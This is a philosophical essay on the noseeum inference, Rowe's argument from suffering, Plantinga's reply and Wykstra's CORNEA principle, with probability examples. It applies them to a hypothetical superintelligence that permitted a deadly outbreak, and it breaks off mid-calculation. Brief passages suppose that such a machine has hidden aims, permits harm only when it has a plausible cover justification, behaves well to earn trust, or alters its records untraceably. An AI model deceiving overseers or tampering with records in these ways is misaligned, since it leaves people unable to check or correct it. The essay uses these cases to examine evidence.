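# The noseeum inference, Wykstra's CORNEA principle and a superintelligence's unexplained permissions

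## Permitted harm and the search for a reason behind it

A noseeum inference is a step from "we can see no X" to "there is probably no X". The best-known example is in an argument for atheism that the American philosopher William Rowe set out in 1979. Rowe began with suffering that seems to serve no purpose, inferred that it serves none, and concluded that God does not exist. Stephen Wykstra (1984), in *The humean obstacle to evidential arguments from suffering*, replied with a condition he named CORNEA, under which failing to see a reason counts against there being one only where people would probably see the reason if it existed.

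Rowe and Wykstra were arguing about God, but the inference applies whenever an agent lets something bad happen and observers cannot work out why. A machine far more intelligent than any person could be such an agent. It would differ from God in that nobody would doubt its existence, its power would be limited, people would have built it, and they could ask it for its reasons. Working out how these differences affect the inference takes a few definitions and some basic probability.

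### Permission, justifying reason and gratuitous harm

To permit a harm is to let it happen while knowing of it and being able to prevent it. A coastguard who never receives the distress call does not permit the drowning, and neither does one who receives it but has no boat.

Philosophers in this debate usually use the word "evil" for what this report calls "harm", and they use it very broadly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Evidential Problem of Evil* defines it to include bodily and mental suffering, unjust treatment, opportunities lost through early death, and anything that keeps someone from a fulfilling and virtuous life. An evil doesn't have to involve a wrongdoer. Earthquakes and leukaemia count as "natural" evils, while "moral" evils are those that people cause by misusing their freedom. An agent can permit harms of either sort.

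A justifying reason is a consideration that makes a permission morally acceptable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism*, the common kind is that the agent had to permit the harm to bring about a greater good or prevent something worse. An agent may also lack the authority to step in, or stepping in may go against the agent's character or projects. Philosophers arguing about God have mostly left these other reasons aside, perhaps because it is hard to say what authority a creator could lack. Lack of authority would be an ordinary reason for a machine that answers to a government.

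Much in that definition depends on the words "had to". *The “Inductive” Argument From Evil* (Russell and Wykstra, 1988) is a dialogue in which three friends argue about God after the murder of a child. Wykstra supplied most of the believer's arguments and Bruce Russell most of the atheist's. One friend, an attorney, observes that surgery may be painful and still do good, but that a decent person who could get the same good without the pain would have to take that "Plan B". Whether a Plan B exists depends on what the agent can do. A parent in a remote village may be right to let a surgeon operate on a child without anaesthetic, but would not be if there were a modern hospital at the end of the street. For an all-powerful being, only logic can rule out a Plan B, since omnipotence, on the usual account, does not extend to contradictions such as square circles.

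A harm is gratuitous if no reason justifies permitting it. Whether a reason justifies permitting it depends on the agent's power, so the same suffering can be gratuitous when one agent permits it but not when another does.

A permission is unexplained when observers can find no justifying reason for it and nobody has given them one. This depends on what the observers have learned, whereas whether a harm is gratuitous depends on the agent's actual reasons and options. For example, a naval commander may leave a convoy undefended so that the enemy will not discover that he reads its codes, and the sailors' families may go decades without an explanation.

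### When a good needs the harm, and when it needs only the permission

The claim that a harm "serves a purpose" can mean two things. It can mean that some good requires the harm itself, or that the good requires only that the agent permit the harm, which contributes nothing to it.

Some goods require the harm that is permitted for their sake. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism*, a father lets his child feel the pain of an injection because the inoculation that protects the child requires it.

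Now take a parent who notices, the evening before a test, that her daughter has not opened a book. She could stand over the girl until the work is done. She decides to leave it to her, because she wants a child who can run her own affairs, and the girl comes home with a bad mark. The mark is no part of the good that the parent had in view. Had the girl sat down at nine o'clock and studied, the parent would have secured everything she wanted, and there would have been no bad mark at all. What the good required was that the parent hold back while a bad mark was a real possibility. (If the parent was counting on the shock of the mark to teach a lesson, the case changes, and the harm itself does some of the work.)

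The distinction affects where an observer should look for a reason. The parent allowed the bad mark in order to leave the choice to the girl. An observer who looks only for some good that the mark did could find none and wrongly conclude that the parent had no reason.

The reason for permitting a harm can also lie in a policy, where inspecting the single case would not reveal it. The atheist in the dialogue by Russell and Wykstra imagines police who stop motorists at random to catch drunk drivers. Past a certain number of stops, the delays make other drivers so hostile that they cause more accidents than the drunk drivers do, so the police should stop no more cars. Suppose that they then wave through a drunk driver who goes on to kill someone. The death serves no purpose, and the police let the driver pass because of the number of cars they had already stopped, not because of anything about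 him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about God, that it may be unreasonable to demand a reason specific to one event when the reason applies to a general policy for events of that kind.

The same character in the dialogue states a limit to reasons of this sort. A mother who wants to teach responsibility must sometimes let her daughter live with the results of wrong choices, but she can still step in to prevent a catastrophe. The general value of holding back does not show that it was right to hold back when a child's life was at stake. Holding back was right only if this intervention, added to the others, would have done more harm than it prevented.

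### The noseeum inference

The dialogue takes place in a region with biting insects so small that people feel the bite but never see what bit them. Locals call them "noseeums", and the believer gives that name to her friend's argument, which moves from "after careful reflection, we see no good that would justify permitting this" to "there is probably no such good".

An obvious objection is that this argues from ignorance, like concluding that other planets are lifeless because nobody has found life on them. The atheist can fairly reply that people constantly reason this way and are right to do so. Someone who looks round an ordinary room and sees no elephant has good reason to think there isn't one.

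Her friend replies that looking hard and seeing no sandfleas gives far less reason to think the room is free of them, and that seeing no strep germs gives no reason worth mentioning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a medical version, in which a doctor drops a needle on the floor, picks it up, looks it over and announces that it carries no bacteria or viruses. However good the doctor's eyesight, the needle would look the same with or without them.

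Kraay (2007), in *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence*, describes Rowe's central step as a move from having no evidence of a satisfactory explanation to having evidence that there is none. Inferences of this form can be very strong or almost worthless, and a simple calculation shows how large the difference is.

### One look into a garage

A common illustration of the point uses a dog and some fleas in a garage. Hall's *Finding the Flaws in Wykstra’s Formulation of Skeptical Theism* takes the example from a handout that reconstructs Wykstra's argument. The figures that follow are invented.

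Suppose you open a garage door, look around once and see neither a dog nor a flea. When there is a dog, someone who looks in like this misses it 1% of the time, and when there is a flea, they miss it 99% of the time. Nobody ever sees an animal that isn't there. Before you looked, you thought there was a 50% chance that the garage held a dog, and the same chance that it held a flea.

If you looked into 200 such garages, 100 with a dog and 100 without, you would see no dog in the 100 that have none, and you would miss the dog in one of the others. That makes 101 garages in which you see no dog, 100 of which have none. The probability that your garage has no dog is therefore 100/101, or .990.

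We can do the same calculation for fleas. You would see no flea in the 100 garages without one, and you would miss the flea in 99 of the 100 that have one. Of the 199 garages in which you see no flea, 100 have none, which makes the probability that a garage has no flea 100/199, or .503. It was .500 before you looked, so you have learned almost nothing by looking.

The prior is the probability you give a claim before considering a piece of evidence, and the posterior is the probability you give it afterwards. Here the claim is that the animal is absent, its prior is .5, and the evidence is that you see nothing. You get from the prior to the posterior using the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. For the dog, the ratio is 1/.01, or 100. For the flea, it is 1/.99, or about 1.01. If the ratio were exactly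 1, the posterior would equal the prior.

The general rule is easiest to state in odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Even odds of 1 to 1, multiplied by 100, become 100 to 1, which is the .990 again.

An even prior is a convention. Writers on the evidential problem of evil often start God's existence at .5, so as to see what suffering does to the figure when all other evidence is set aside, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers object to this. A different starting point can matter a good deal:

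| Prior probability that the animal is absent | After seeing no dog | After seeing no flea |
|---|---|---|
| .1 | .917 | .101 |
| .5 | .990 | .503 |
| .9 | .999 | .901 |

A person who ends at .901, the bottom right figure, is entitled to be fairly confident that the garage has no fleas, but looking inside added only .001 to that confidence. Russell and Wykstra explain this with a distinction from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Evidence confirms a claim in the "static" sense when the claim is more likely true than false given that evidence, and in the "dynamic" sense when the evidence raises the claim's probability. Someone who already thought a harm pointless may look for a reason, find none, and credit the search with a conviction they already held.

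Hall suggests a better search, which is to put a flea-free dog in the garage and examine it later. Suppose that this test misses fleas only 5% of the time, never gives a false alarm, and makes errors independently of yours. The earlier posterior of .503 becomes the prior, the likelihood ratio is now 20, and a clean dog raises the probability that there are no fleas to .953. Hall uses the example to argue that the comparison with God fails, because nobody can run a second test of this kind for divine purposes.

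### The outbreak case

Suppose a country has handed its disease control to a superintelligence, a machine that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. It reads the laboratory results, allocates the vaccines and sends out the medical teams. One autumn it detected a dangerous infection in a single town. Its records show that it recognised the danger at once and had the staff and supplies to stop the spread within days, but it did not act. Many people in the town fell ill and some died. Doctors, officials and bereaved families have since looked for a reason and found none, and the machine has given none.

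No superintelligence exists as of October 2026, since no AI system far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. The most capable systems can carry out programming and research tasks that take a skilled person many hours, and they match or beat experts on some tests of mathematics and coding, but people still set their goals and have to catch their mistakes.

In the terms defined above, the machine permitted the outbreak, and its permission is unexplained. The deaths may or may not have been gratuitous. Perhaps infection with this strain protects people against a deadlier one that is coming, and no vaccine would do the same. In that case the good required the harm itself. Or perhaps the machine leaves certain decisions to local health officers so that the country can still manage without it, and the officers in this town failed. Then the good required only the permission,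 and anyone looking for a good that the illness achieved will find none. The machine may also have had no good reason. It may have misjudged the danger of waiting, or it may not care about the people in the town.

The doctors and officials are like someone who has looked into the garage and seen nothing, but nobody has told them how often a search like theirs misses a reason that is there. If they would overlook a justifying reason about as rarely as a person overlooks a dog, their failure to find one is close to proof that the deaths were gratuitous, but if they would overlook it as often as a person overlooks a flea, they have learned hardly anything.

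## Rowe: a reason we cannot find is probably not there

Rowe's argument for atheism works only if looking for God's reasons is more like looking for a dog, which we would probably see if it were there, than looking for a flea. He defended the argument for more than twenty-five years and revised it several times, partly in response to critics.

### The fawn and the child

The best-known version is in Rowe's 1979 paper, *The Problem of Evil and Some Varieties of Atheism*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes its two premises and conclusion, which come to this:

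1. Some intense suffering occurs that an all-powerful, all-knowing being could have prevented at no cost, meaning that no greater good would have been lost and nothing as bad or worse let in.
2. An all-knowing, wholly good being would prevent any intense suffering that it could prevent at no cost in this sense.
3. So there is no all-powerful, all-knowing, wholly good being.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them.

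Rowe thought the second premise was the less controversial one, and most philosophers on both sides have agreed. If God could get everything he wanted without some horror, it is hard to see why he would permit it. The main dissenters are "open theists", who believe that God does not know in advance what free creatures will do, and that he risked gratuitous harm by creating them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says this objection barely weakens Rowe's argument, because he can restate the premise to cover general policies as well as single harms.

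Rowe supported the first premise, a claim about what happens in the world, with an example. Lightning starts a forest fire, and a fawn is terribly burned and lies in agony for several days before it dies. Nobody sees this or learns anything from it. A fawn has no free will to misuse and no moral character to improve, so two of the usual explanations of suffering do not apply. Rowe (2006), in *Friendly Atheism, Skeptical Theism, and the Problem of Evil*, puts the time at five days and asks why an all-powerful being would need all five. If some good did require the fawn to suffer, it would have to be one that neither four days of agony nor an instant death could have secured.

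Bruce Russell added a case in which a person did the harm. In Flint, Michigan, early on New Year's Day 1986, a man raped, beat and strangled a five-year-old girl, the daughter of the woman he lived with. Rowe adopted it alongside the fawn case to have one hard example each of natural and moral evil.

Rowe did not need both examples to succeed, because a single gratuitous harm makes the first premise true. He thought that even if someone discovered what justified these two, it would be unreasonable to believe that all the horrors that happen every day are justified.

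### From the goods we know to all goods

By 1988 Rowe was supporting the first premise with an inference between two statements, which philosophers have called P and Q ever since:

- P: No good we know of would justify an all-powerful, all-knowing being in permitting the fawn's suffering or the child's murder.
- Q: No good at all would justify such a being in permitting them.

Rowe argued that P makes Q probable.

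Rowe used "a good we know of" broadly. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we know of a good if we can conceive of it and recognise that it is good in itself, as happiness, love and the exercise of virtue are. It need not have happened yet, and we need not know that it ever will, but it can justify a permission only if it happens at some point. Eternal bliss for the murdered child counts, even though nobody has a clear idea of what it would be like. A believer therefore cannot answer Rowe just by mentioning heaven, because Rowe has already considered it.

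Rowe believed P because, for every good he considered, an all-powerful being could have brought it about without permitting the harm, or the good was not valuable enough to justify permitting it. If the fire taught someone to manage forests better, for example, an all-powerful being could have taught the same lesson without letting the fawn burn. Eternal life with God is valuable enough to justify permitting any harm, but it does not appear to require that the fawn burn.

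The step from P to Q is ordinary induction from a sample. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it to the reasoning of a gardener who has grown many varieties of hot pepper, has never seen one flower in early spring, and concludes that no hot pepper does. Nobody expects the gardener to grow every variety first. In the same way, Rowe had considered many goods of different kinds and found none that would justify permitting the suffering, so he concluded that there was probably none. He did not claim to have proved this, and he allowed that the justifying good might be one nobody has thought of, or a familiar one with an unnoticed connection to the suffering.

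Since this reasoning starts from a sample of goods rather than from how the suffering strikes us, it may seem to escape Wykstra's condition. The philosopher Michael Bergmann replied that it needs a representative sample, because a gardener who had grown only habaneros could not generalise to all hot peppers. He argued that we have no good reason to think that the goods we know of are representative of all the goods there are. He said the same of harms and of the ways in which goods depend on permitting harms. He did not claim that our sample is unrepresentative.

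This is a serious objection, and Rowe admitted that it had "somewhat diminished" his confidence in the step. He answered partly by appealing to God's failure to comfort people who suffer, and partly by arguing that the objection threatens believers' own beliefs. Christians expect God to give the faithful eternal life. But if we have no idea what goods God knows of, there may be a greater one that requires him to withhold it. Rowe's example was the redemption of Satan and the other fallen angels, which for all we know could require God to deny the faithful their place in heaven. This argument gives Christians a reason to be wary of Bergmann's reply, but it doesn't show that the goods we know of are a fair sample.

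Critics have also attacked P. A familiar good might justify the fawn's suffering through a connection we have missed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a chess novice who knows that the grandmaster wants to win but may not understand how a particular move helps. *Reply to Rowe* similarly objects that Rowe seems to assume that connections we do not detect are probably not there. Plantinga (1998), in *Degenerate Evidence and Rowe's New Evidential Argument from Evil*, therefore asked for a weaker premise, that no good we know of is one that we *know* to justify these harms. Most believers could accept that premise but not P, because they think that God has a reason and that it may well be a good they have heard of.

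### The 1996 version

In 1996 Rowe called the argument from P to Q "at best, a weak argument" and dropped it. He instead argued directly from P that God probably does not exist, using the rule for updating probabilities that the garage example illustrated. Plantinga restates the calculation before criticising it.

It has three inputs. The first is the prior probability that God exists, given only the background information that thoughtful believers and unbelievers share. The second is the probability of P if God exists. Rowe set both at .5. The third is the probability of P if God does not exist, which is 1, because P is false only if God exists and some known good justifies him in permitting these harms.

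Imagine 200 possible worlds, 100 with God and 100 without. P is true in all 100 worlds without God and in 50 of the others. That makes 150 worlds in which P is true, and God exists in 50 of them. In symbols:

probability of God given P = (.5 × .5) / (.5 × .5 + 1 × .5) = .25 / .75 = 1/3

Learning P therefore takes the probability of God from one half to one third. Rowe pointed out that he did not need P to have a probability of exactly .5 if God exists. Any figure below 1 makes God less probable than before. This is correct, but the size of the drop depends heavily on the figure:

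| Probability of P if God exists | Probability of God after learning P |
|---|---|
| .1 | .091 |
| .5 | .333 |
| .9 | .474 |
| .99 | .497 |

The left-hand column corresponds to the chance of missing an animal that is in the garage. Someone who thinks God's reasons would nearly always be beyond us will choose a figure near .99, and for that person P is almost no evidence. Plantinga says he has no idea how anyone could work out the right figure. So although Rowe had dropped the step to Q, he still needed grounds for thinking we would have a fair chance of knowing the good that justified God, if there was one.

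### Plantinga's objection

Plantinga's main objection is that P follows trivially from God's non-existence, as Rowe had noted, and that anyone can produce evidence of this sort for almost any conclusion.

Suppose that you are barefoot, and that the probability of this was .5 if God exists. Then the statement "Either God does not exist or you are barefoot" is true. It was certain to be true if God does not exist, and had a probability of .5 if God does. These are Rowe's figures, so the probability that God exists falls to one third. If Martha held one of 100 lottery tickets and won, the statement "Either God does not exist or Martha won" lowers the probability even further, to just under .01.

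A believer can argue the same way for God's existence. "Either God exists or you are barefoot" raises the probability that God exists to two thirds, and "Either God exists or Martha won" raises it to .99.

Being barefoot is obviously not evidence about whether God exists. The mistake was to learn only that you are barefoot and then reason from a weaker either-or statement that includes the desired conclusion. Plantinga calls this "degenerate evidence". He argues that P, in his reworded form, amounts to "Either there is no God or no good we know of is known to justify these harms". When people think about the fawn and the child, they learn only the second half. A believer could equally well start from "Either there is a God or no good we know of is known to justify these harms" and arrive at a probability of two thirds that God exists.

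To avoid the mistake, we should calculate with the second half alone, since that is what we have learned. Plantinga lets us do this without assuming that God exists by defining "justify" so that a good justifies a harm if it would justify a perfect being, if there were one, in permitting it. We then need to know how probable it is that we would recognise no such good if God exists, and how probable if he does not. Neither figure is automatically 1. If they were, say, .5 and .9, the probability that God exists would fall from .5 to .357. If both were .9, it would stay at .5.

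Plantinga's objection therefore defeats the argument from P as Rowe stated it, but it doesn't show that our failure to find a reason is irrelevant. Being barefoot is irrelevant because it is just as likely if God exists as if he doesn't. Rowe and his critics disagree about whether the same is true of failing to find a reason. Plantinga himself says that evil gives some believers something to worry about, though he doubts that probabilities alone can capture that worry.

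### A machine that certainly exists

Rowe and Plantinga were arguing only about God, and neither of them proposes the extension to a machine that follows.

In Rowe's calculation, P is certain if there is no God, because a being that doesn't exist permits nothing. The machine in the outbreak case does exist, and everyone agrees that it permitted the outbreak. If it didn't act for a good reason, it made a mistake or has aims other than people's welfare. For this case, P becomes the statement that no good we know of justifies the machine in permitting the outbreak. The probability of P, given that the machine erred or has other aims, is no longer 1.

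To see why, suppose that a flood struck the next province that autumn, and that many more people would have died there if the medical teams had gone to the town. Suppose also that the machine held the teams back because it misjudged the infection, or because it did not care about the town. A good we know of would still justify what it did, so P would be false even though the machine had not acted for a good reason.

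The table below uses invented figures to show how much this matters. It starts with an even chance that the machine acted for a good reason, and keeps Rowe's .5 as the probability of P if it did.

| Probability of P if the machine erred or has other aims | Probability that it acted for a good reason, after learning P |
|---|---|
| 1 | .333 |
| .8 | .385 |
| .5 | .500 |
| .3 | .625 |

The first row is Rowe's result. In the third row, P is equally probable either way, so learning it changes nothing. In the last row, failing to find a good reason makes it more probable that there was one. This may look like an error, but an auditor who knew that an embezzler took money only when he could produce a plausible receipt would be less suspicious of a payment with no receipt. A machine that had other aims and wanted to keep people's trust might likewise permit harms only when a respectable justification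 was available.

The probability would be 1 again if we asked only whether the deaths in the town were gratuitous, because if nothing justified permitting them, then no good we know of did. But the answer would not settle whether the machine's judgement and aims were sound, since a machine with poor judgement or bad aims can permit a harm that happens to be justified.

P is also harder to establish for a machine. Rowe could dismiss many goods because an all-powerful being could have obtained them without the harm. Investigators of the outbreak cannot do this by reflection, because a machine with limited power may have had no other way to obtain the good. The investigators know from the records that it had enough staff and supplies to save the town, but they would also have to find out who else needed them that week. Unlike the options open to God, this can be checked in duty rosters and stock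 lists.

### The G. E. Moore shift

A believer may accept that Rowe's reasoning has some force and still reject his conclusion. Rowe himself described this reply in 1979 and named it after the English philosopher G. E. Moore. Moore responded to arguments that nobody can know that physical objects exist by saying he was more certain of an ordinary fact, such as that he was holding a pencil, than of the arguments' premises.

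A believer who makes the same move keeps Rowe's second premise and turns the argument round:

1. There is an all-powerful, all-knowing, wholly good being.
2. Such a being would prevent any intense suffering that it could prevent at no cost.
3. So no suffering occurs that such a being could have prevented at no cost.

This argument is as valid as Rowe's. Which of the two a person should accept depends on whether they have better reason to believe that God exists or that some suffering is gratuitous. Rowe suggests that a personal experience of God might give someone better reason to believe that God exists, and he grants that a person with stronger reasons of this kind would be justified in believing that an unknown good explains the fawn's suffering. *Sceptical Theism and Evidential Arguments from Evil* defends arguments like Rowe's against skeptical theists but accepts the Moore shift as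 a perfectly satisfactory response to those arguments.

The shift differs from Bergmann's reply because a believer who makes it can admit that the suffering is evidence against God, while holding that she has stronger evidence for God. Suppose this stronger evidence makes her .99 sure that God exists, which is odds of 99 to 1. On Rowe's figures, P is twice as probable without God as with him, so learning P halves her odds to 49.5 to 1, and she is still .98 sure. Since she accepts P, she should be just as sure that some good she does not know of justifies what God permitted.

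Plantinga's poker example helps explain why this can be reasonable. A player draws the one card that completes his straight. The draw was very improbable given everything else he knows, but he is right to believe it happened because he can see the card. Plantinga thinks belief in God may also have a source of its own. If it does, the believer need not give up her belief merely because it is improbable given everything else she knows.

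The families in the town could make a Moore shift about the machine too. They might have strong evidence from before the outbreak that it permits harm only when it has to. Perhaps it had held back many times in earlier years, and investigators later found a justifying reason each time. If this evidence put the odds in the machine's favour at 99 to 1, the families could reason as the believer does and conclude that it probably had a reason they have not discovered.

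The evidence for trusting the machine would have to be independent of the outbreak. It would be circular to count this outbreak as justified as part of the proof that the machine permits only justified harms. Past good behaviour would also be weaker evidence if a machine with other aims would have behaved just as well to gain trust. The families would need evidence of the machine's competence as well as its goodwill. The God of Rowe's argument knows everything and so cannot make a mistake, but a machine that cared about everyone in the town could still have misjudged how fast the infection would spread.

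## Wykstra: not seeing a reason counts only where one would be seen

A believer who makes the Moore shift can accept that the fawn's suffering is evidence against God, but claims to have better evidence that God exists. Wykstra objected to an earlier step in Rowe's argument. He argued in 1984 that our failure to find a reason for the suffering does not even entitle us to say that there appears to be none.

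### The wording of 1984

CORNEA stands for "Condition Of ReasoNable Epistemic Access". Perrine, in *On An Epistemic Cornerstone of Skeptical Theism*, quotes the original wording, which is dense. In plainer words it comes to this:

> A person may claim "it appears that p" on the basis of a situation she is aware of only if she can reasonably believe that, if p were false, the situation would probably have been different in a way she could notice, given her faculties and how she has used them.

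In a noseeum inference, someone looks for a reason, sees none, and concludes that there is none. Under Wykstra's CORNEA principle, she may say that there appears to be no reason only if she can reasonably believe that she would probably have noticed one if it existed.

In Wykstra's usage, someone who says "it appears that p" is treating what she has seen as evidence for p, good enough to justify believing p if nothing else counts against it. Many readers have taken "appears" to mean only how things strike a person. A straight stick half under water looks bent to everybody, but someone who knows this should not say, in Wykstra's sense, that it appears bent, because a straight stick would look the same. So CORNEA does not forbid a grieving parent to say that a death strikes her as pointless, and applies only when she offers that impression as evidence.

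The person need not have thought about whether she would notice, as long as it would be reasonable for her to believe she would. Someone who glances into a room and sees no elephant rarely asks herself whether she would have seen one, but it would be reasonable for her to believe so.

Her "faculties" are what she has to work with, such as human eyesight. "The use she has made of them" covers how well she has looked, since someone with good eyesight will still miss a letter in a drawer she hasn't opened. Perrine suspects the phrase is redundant, because what a person can reasonably believe always depends on her faculties and her use of them. Wykstra did not have machines in mind, but his condition applies to any search, and the phrase is still a useful reminder in the outbreak case. Suppose two equally clever officials have found no reason for the machine's inaction, one after reading the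 newspapers and the other after a month with the duty rosters. If the medical teams were needed elsewhere, probably only the second official would have noticed.

The words "only if" make CORNEA a necessary condition for having a right to the claim, but someone who meets it may still lack that right for some other reason.

### The doctor and the needle

Wykstra and Perrine (2012), in *Foundations of Skeptical Theism*, go through the case of the dropped needle step by step. The doctor has inspected the needle he dropped and is about to inject you with it. When you object that it may be contaminated, he reasons like this:

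1. However hard we try, we can see no viruses on the needle.
2. So it appears that there are no viruses on the needle.
3. So, unless something else tells against it, there are probably no viruses on the needle.

Nobody would accept the conclusion, but the doctor's mistake is harder to find. The step from 2 to 3 relies on what the British philosopher Richard Swinburne calls the "principle of credulity", which says that it is reasonable to believe things are as they appear until you have grounds for doubt. People could hardly manage without some such principle, and Wykstra does not attack it. He thinks the mistake is in the step from 1 to 2. The doctor would see exactly what he sees now if there were viruses on the needle, so he cannot even claim that there appear to be none.

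The doctor is not entitled to 2, so you don't have to produce evidence of contamination to dispute 3. If he were entitled to 2, he would also be entitled to 3 until you produced some.

Suppose the doctor instead sent the needle to a laboratory whose test rarely misses a virus, and the test came back negative. He could then reasonably believe that a contaminated needle would have tested positive, so he would meet the condition that he failed when he relied on his eyes.

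Rowe's early argument has the same three steps. We can see no good that would justify God in permitting the fawn's suffering, so there appears to be no such good, and so there probably is none. Wykstra again objects to the step from seeing no such good to there appearing to be none.

### What Rowe accepted and what he denied

CORNEA does not refute Rowe by itself. Wykstra also needed the claim that if God had a reason for permitting the fawn's suffering, we would probably not see it. Merlussi and Miranda's *What's wrong with the counterfactual-based objection to CORNEA?* quotes his suggestion that God's wisdom is to ours roughly as an adult's is to a one-month-old baby's.

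According to Perrine, Rowe accepted CORNEA, or at least did not contest it, and argued only that Wykstra was wrong about God's reasons. CORNEA is a rule about evidence and does not mention God, so an atheist can consistently accept it and still think that God's reasons, if he had any, would usually be visible to us.

The same separation helps with the machine. Anyone who accepts CORNEA for needles and fawns should accept it for the outbreak. But how often investigators would miss a machine's reasons depends on that machine and those investigators, and can't be settled by Wykstra's comparison with a baby.

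### Levering evidence

After Rowe stopped using the word "appears", Wykstra needed a version of CORNEA without it. In 1996 he described the evidence he had in mind as "levering evidence", which is strong enough to move a person from disbelief, or from an even balance, to belief. He and Perrine later modelled belief as a probability of .99 or higher, disbelief as .01 or lower, and an even balance as .5. In this model, levering evidence raises a claim's probability from .5 or lower to .99 or higher.

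Perrine admits that .99 is somewhat arbitrary, but he has reasons for not choosing 1. A person who gave a belief a probability of 1 could never lower it, whatever she learned later. If belief required a probability of 1, the model also could not represent that he is surer that he is sitting down than that the sun will rise tomorrow, although he believes both. A probability of .99 is easier to reach than it sounds. If a colleague mentions that he has three children, you will normally believe him, even if you had no idea before.

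Much real evidence is weaker than this. Wykstra and Perrine adapt an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober, in which a careless card dealer lets you see that the next card is red. This doubles the chance that it is the jack of hearts, from 1 in 52 to 1 in 26, so the glimpse is evidence in Carnap's dynamic sense. But you would be foolish to believe that it is that card.

Whether evidence is levering depends on its weight when considered by itself. Wykstra and Perrine compare this to Justice putting a single item on level scales to see how far they tip, before adding what belongs on the other side. Stronger evidence could therefore still outweigh levering evidence, as in the Moore shift.

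Under the revised version of CORNEA, a person may claim to have levering evidence for a hypothesis only if she can reasonably believe that the evidence would probably have been different if the hypothesis were false. Wykstra and Perrine distinguish this from CORE, under which something is levering evidence only if it would in fact probably have been different. A surveyor whose damp meter broke overnight, with no outward sign, can reasonably believe that it would have detected damp. She meets CORNEA's condition, but under CORE her dry reading is not levering evidence. Investigators of the outbreak would be in her position if the machine had altered its records without leaving a trace.

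Wykstra and Perrine take "would probably have been different" to mean that the probability of the evidence, given that the hypothesis is false, is less than .5. Perrine's 2022 paper builds this condition into a principle he calls CORNEA-1, a label he and Wykstra had earlier used for the 1984 wording. Under the 2022 principle, a person is justified in believing that some evidence is levering evidence for a hypothesis only if she is justified in believing that the probability of the evidence, given that the hypothesis is false, is below .5. Both uses of "justified" mean justified unless something else counts against the belief.

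A noseeum inference uses the evidence that we see no reason to support the hypothesis that there is none. The probability that must be below .5 is therefore the chance that we would miss a reason if there were one.

Perrine's principle does not mention seeing or appearing, and he points out that it applies to any argument that claims to offer levering evidence. Rowe's step from the goods we know of to all goods is an induction from a sample, but it still has to meet this condition if it is meant to take an undecided person all the way to belief.

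### How rarely must we miss a reason?

A chance of missing that is just below .5 would not come close to levering anyone. To see what would, suppose for the moment that people never imagine a reason where there is none. Then we are certain to see no reason if none exists, and if m is the chance of missing a reason that exists, the likelihood ratio is 1/m. A person who starts at even odds ends at odds of 1/m to 1. A probability of .99 is odds of 99 to 1, so she reaches it only if

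m ≤ 1/99, or about .0101

To reach .9, which is odds of 9 to 1, she needs m to be at most 1/9, or about .111.

| Chance of missing a reason that exists | Probability that there is no reason, starting from .5 |
|---|---|
| .5 | .667 |
| .25 | .800 |
| .111 | .900 |
| .05 | .952 |
| .0101 | .990 |

An observer who would miss 49 out of every 100 reasons passes Perrine's test, but when she sees no reason, she should be only 67.1% confident that there is none.

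Less favourable assumptions lower the limit on m further. Someone who starts with odds of three to one that there is a reason needs a likelihood ratio of 297, so m can be at most about .0034. People also sometimes invent reasons. If they do so in a fifth of cases where there is none, the chance that they see nothing in such a case is .8 instead of 1, and someone starting at even odds needs an m of at most .8/99, about .0081.

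Perrine's own proof contains this stricter requirement, though a slip hides it. He considers evidence that raises the probability of a hypothesis from .5 or lower to above .99. He says that the probability that the hypothesis is false, multiplied by the probability of the evidence if it is false, is at most about .052. If the evidence had a probability of .5 or more when the hypothesis was false, that product would be at least .25, so the probability of the evidence when the hypothesis is false must be below .5.

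The figure of .052 should be about .005, because the corresponding product for a true hypothesis is at most .5 and the product for a false one is at most 1/99 of that. The error doesn't affect Perrine's conclusion, since .25 is too large on either figure. The corrected figure also gives the limit of about .01 again, because the hypothesis has at least a .5 chance of being false and .005 divided by .5 is .01.

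By this standard, Rowe would have to show an undecided person that we would overlook a justifying reason no more than about once in a hundred times. His defenders can fairly reply that Wykstra and Perrine set this standard, and that .9 is plenty for a reasonable belief. Even at .9, we could miss no more than one reason in nine. Similarly, if an official inquiry into the outbreak began undecided and wanted to announce with .99 confidence that nothing justified permitting the deaths, its methods would have to catch about 99 of every hundred justifying reasons.

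The starting point in the definition matters too, because someone who is nearly convinced already can come to believe on much weaker evidence. Tweedt, in *Defusing the Common Sense Problem of Evil*, imagines a person on the verge of believing that there is gratuitous evil who then has a vivid experience of suffering. The probability of her having that experience was 1 if there is gratuitous evil and .51 if there is not. If her credence in gratuitous evil started at .985, it rises to .992, which moves her from suspended judgement to belief even though .51 fails the test of being below .5. Tweedt concludes that "likely" in CORNEA should be "more likely". Perrine avoids the problem by counting evidence as levering only if it could move someone to belief from a credence of .5 or below.

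### The child who always naps

In *Cornea and Inductive Evidence*, McBrayer (2009) argued that CORNEA is false because it would leave us without evidence for much of what we believe by induction. He thinks it amounts to a "sensitivity" condition, like the one the philosopher Robert Nozick proposed for knowledge. Your belief that the wind chimes on your patio are ringing is sensitive when you would not hold it if the chimes were silent. Beliefs about things we have not yet observed often fail this test.

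McBrayer gives the example of his son, who almost always naps from two until four. Knowing this, McBrayer believes at three o'clock that his son is asleep. If a spicy lunch had kept the boy awake, McBrayer would have exactly the same evidence. CORNEA therefore seems to imply that he has no evidence that his son is asleep, which is absurd.

The objection assumes that "if the boy were awake" refers to the possible situation most like the actual one except that the boy is awake, in which all his earlier naps still took place. Wykstra and Perrine say that they never intended this reading. They want to know how probable the father's evidence is, given that the boy is awake today. Merlussi and Miranda apply this reply to the nap, but they begin by supposing that the evidence is levering and work back to what the probability must be. We can calculate it directly with a few invented figures.

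Say that the boy has napped on each of the last 90 days, and that before his father knew anything about him, every rate of napping from never to always seemed equally likely. Then every total from 0 to 90 naps was equally likely as well, and the chance of 90 naps in 90 days was 1/91. By the same reasoning, the chance of 91 naps in 91 days was 1/92. The difference between them is the chance of 90 naps followed by a day without one:

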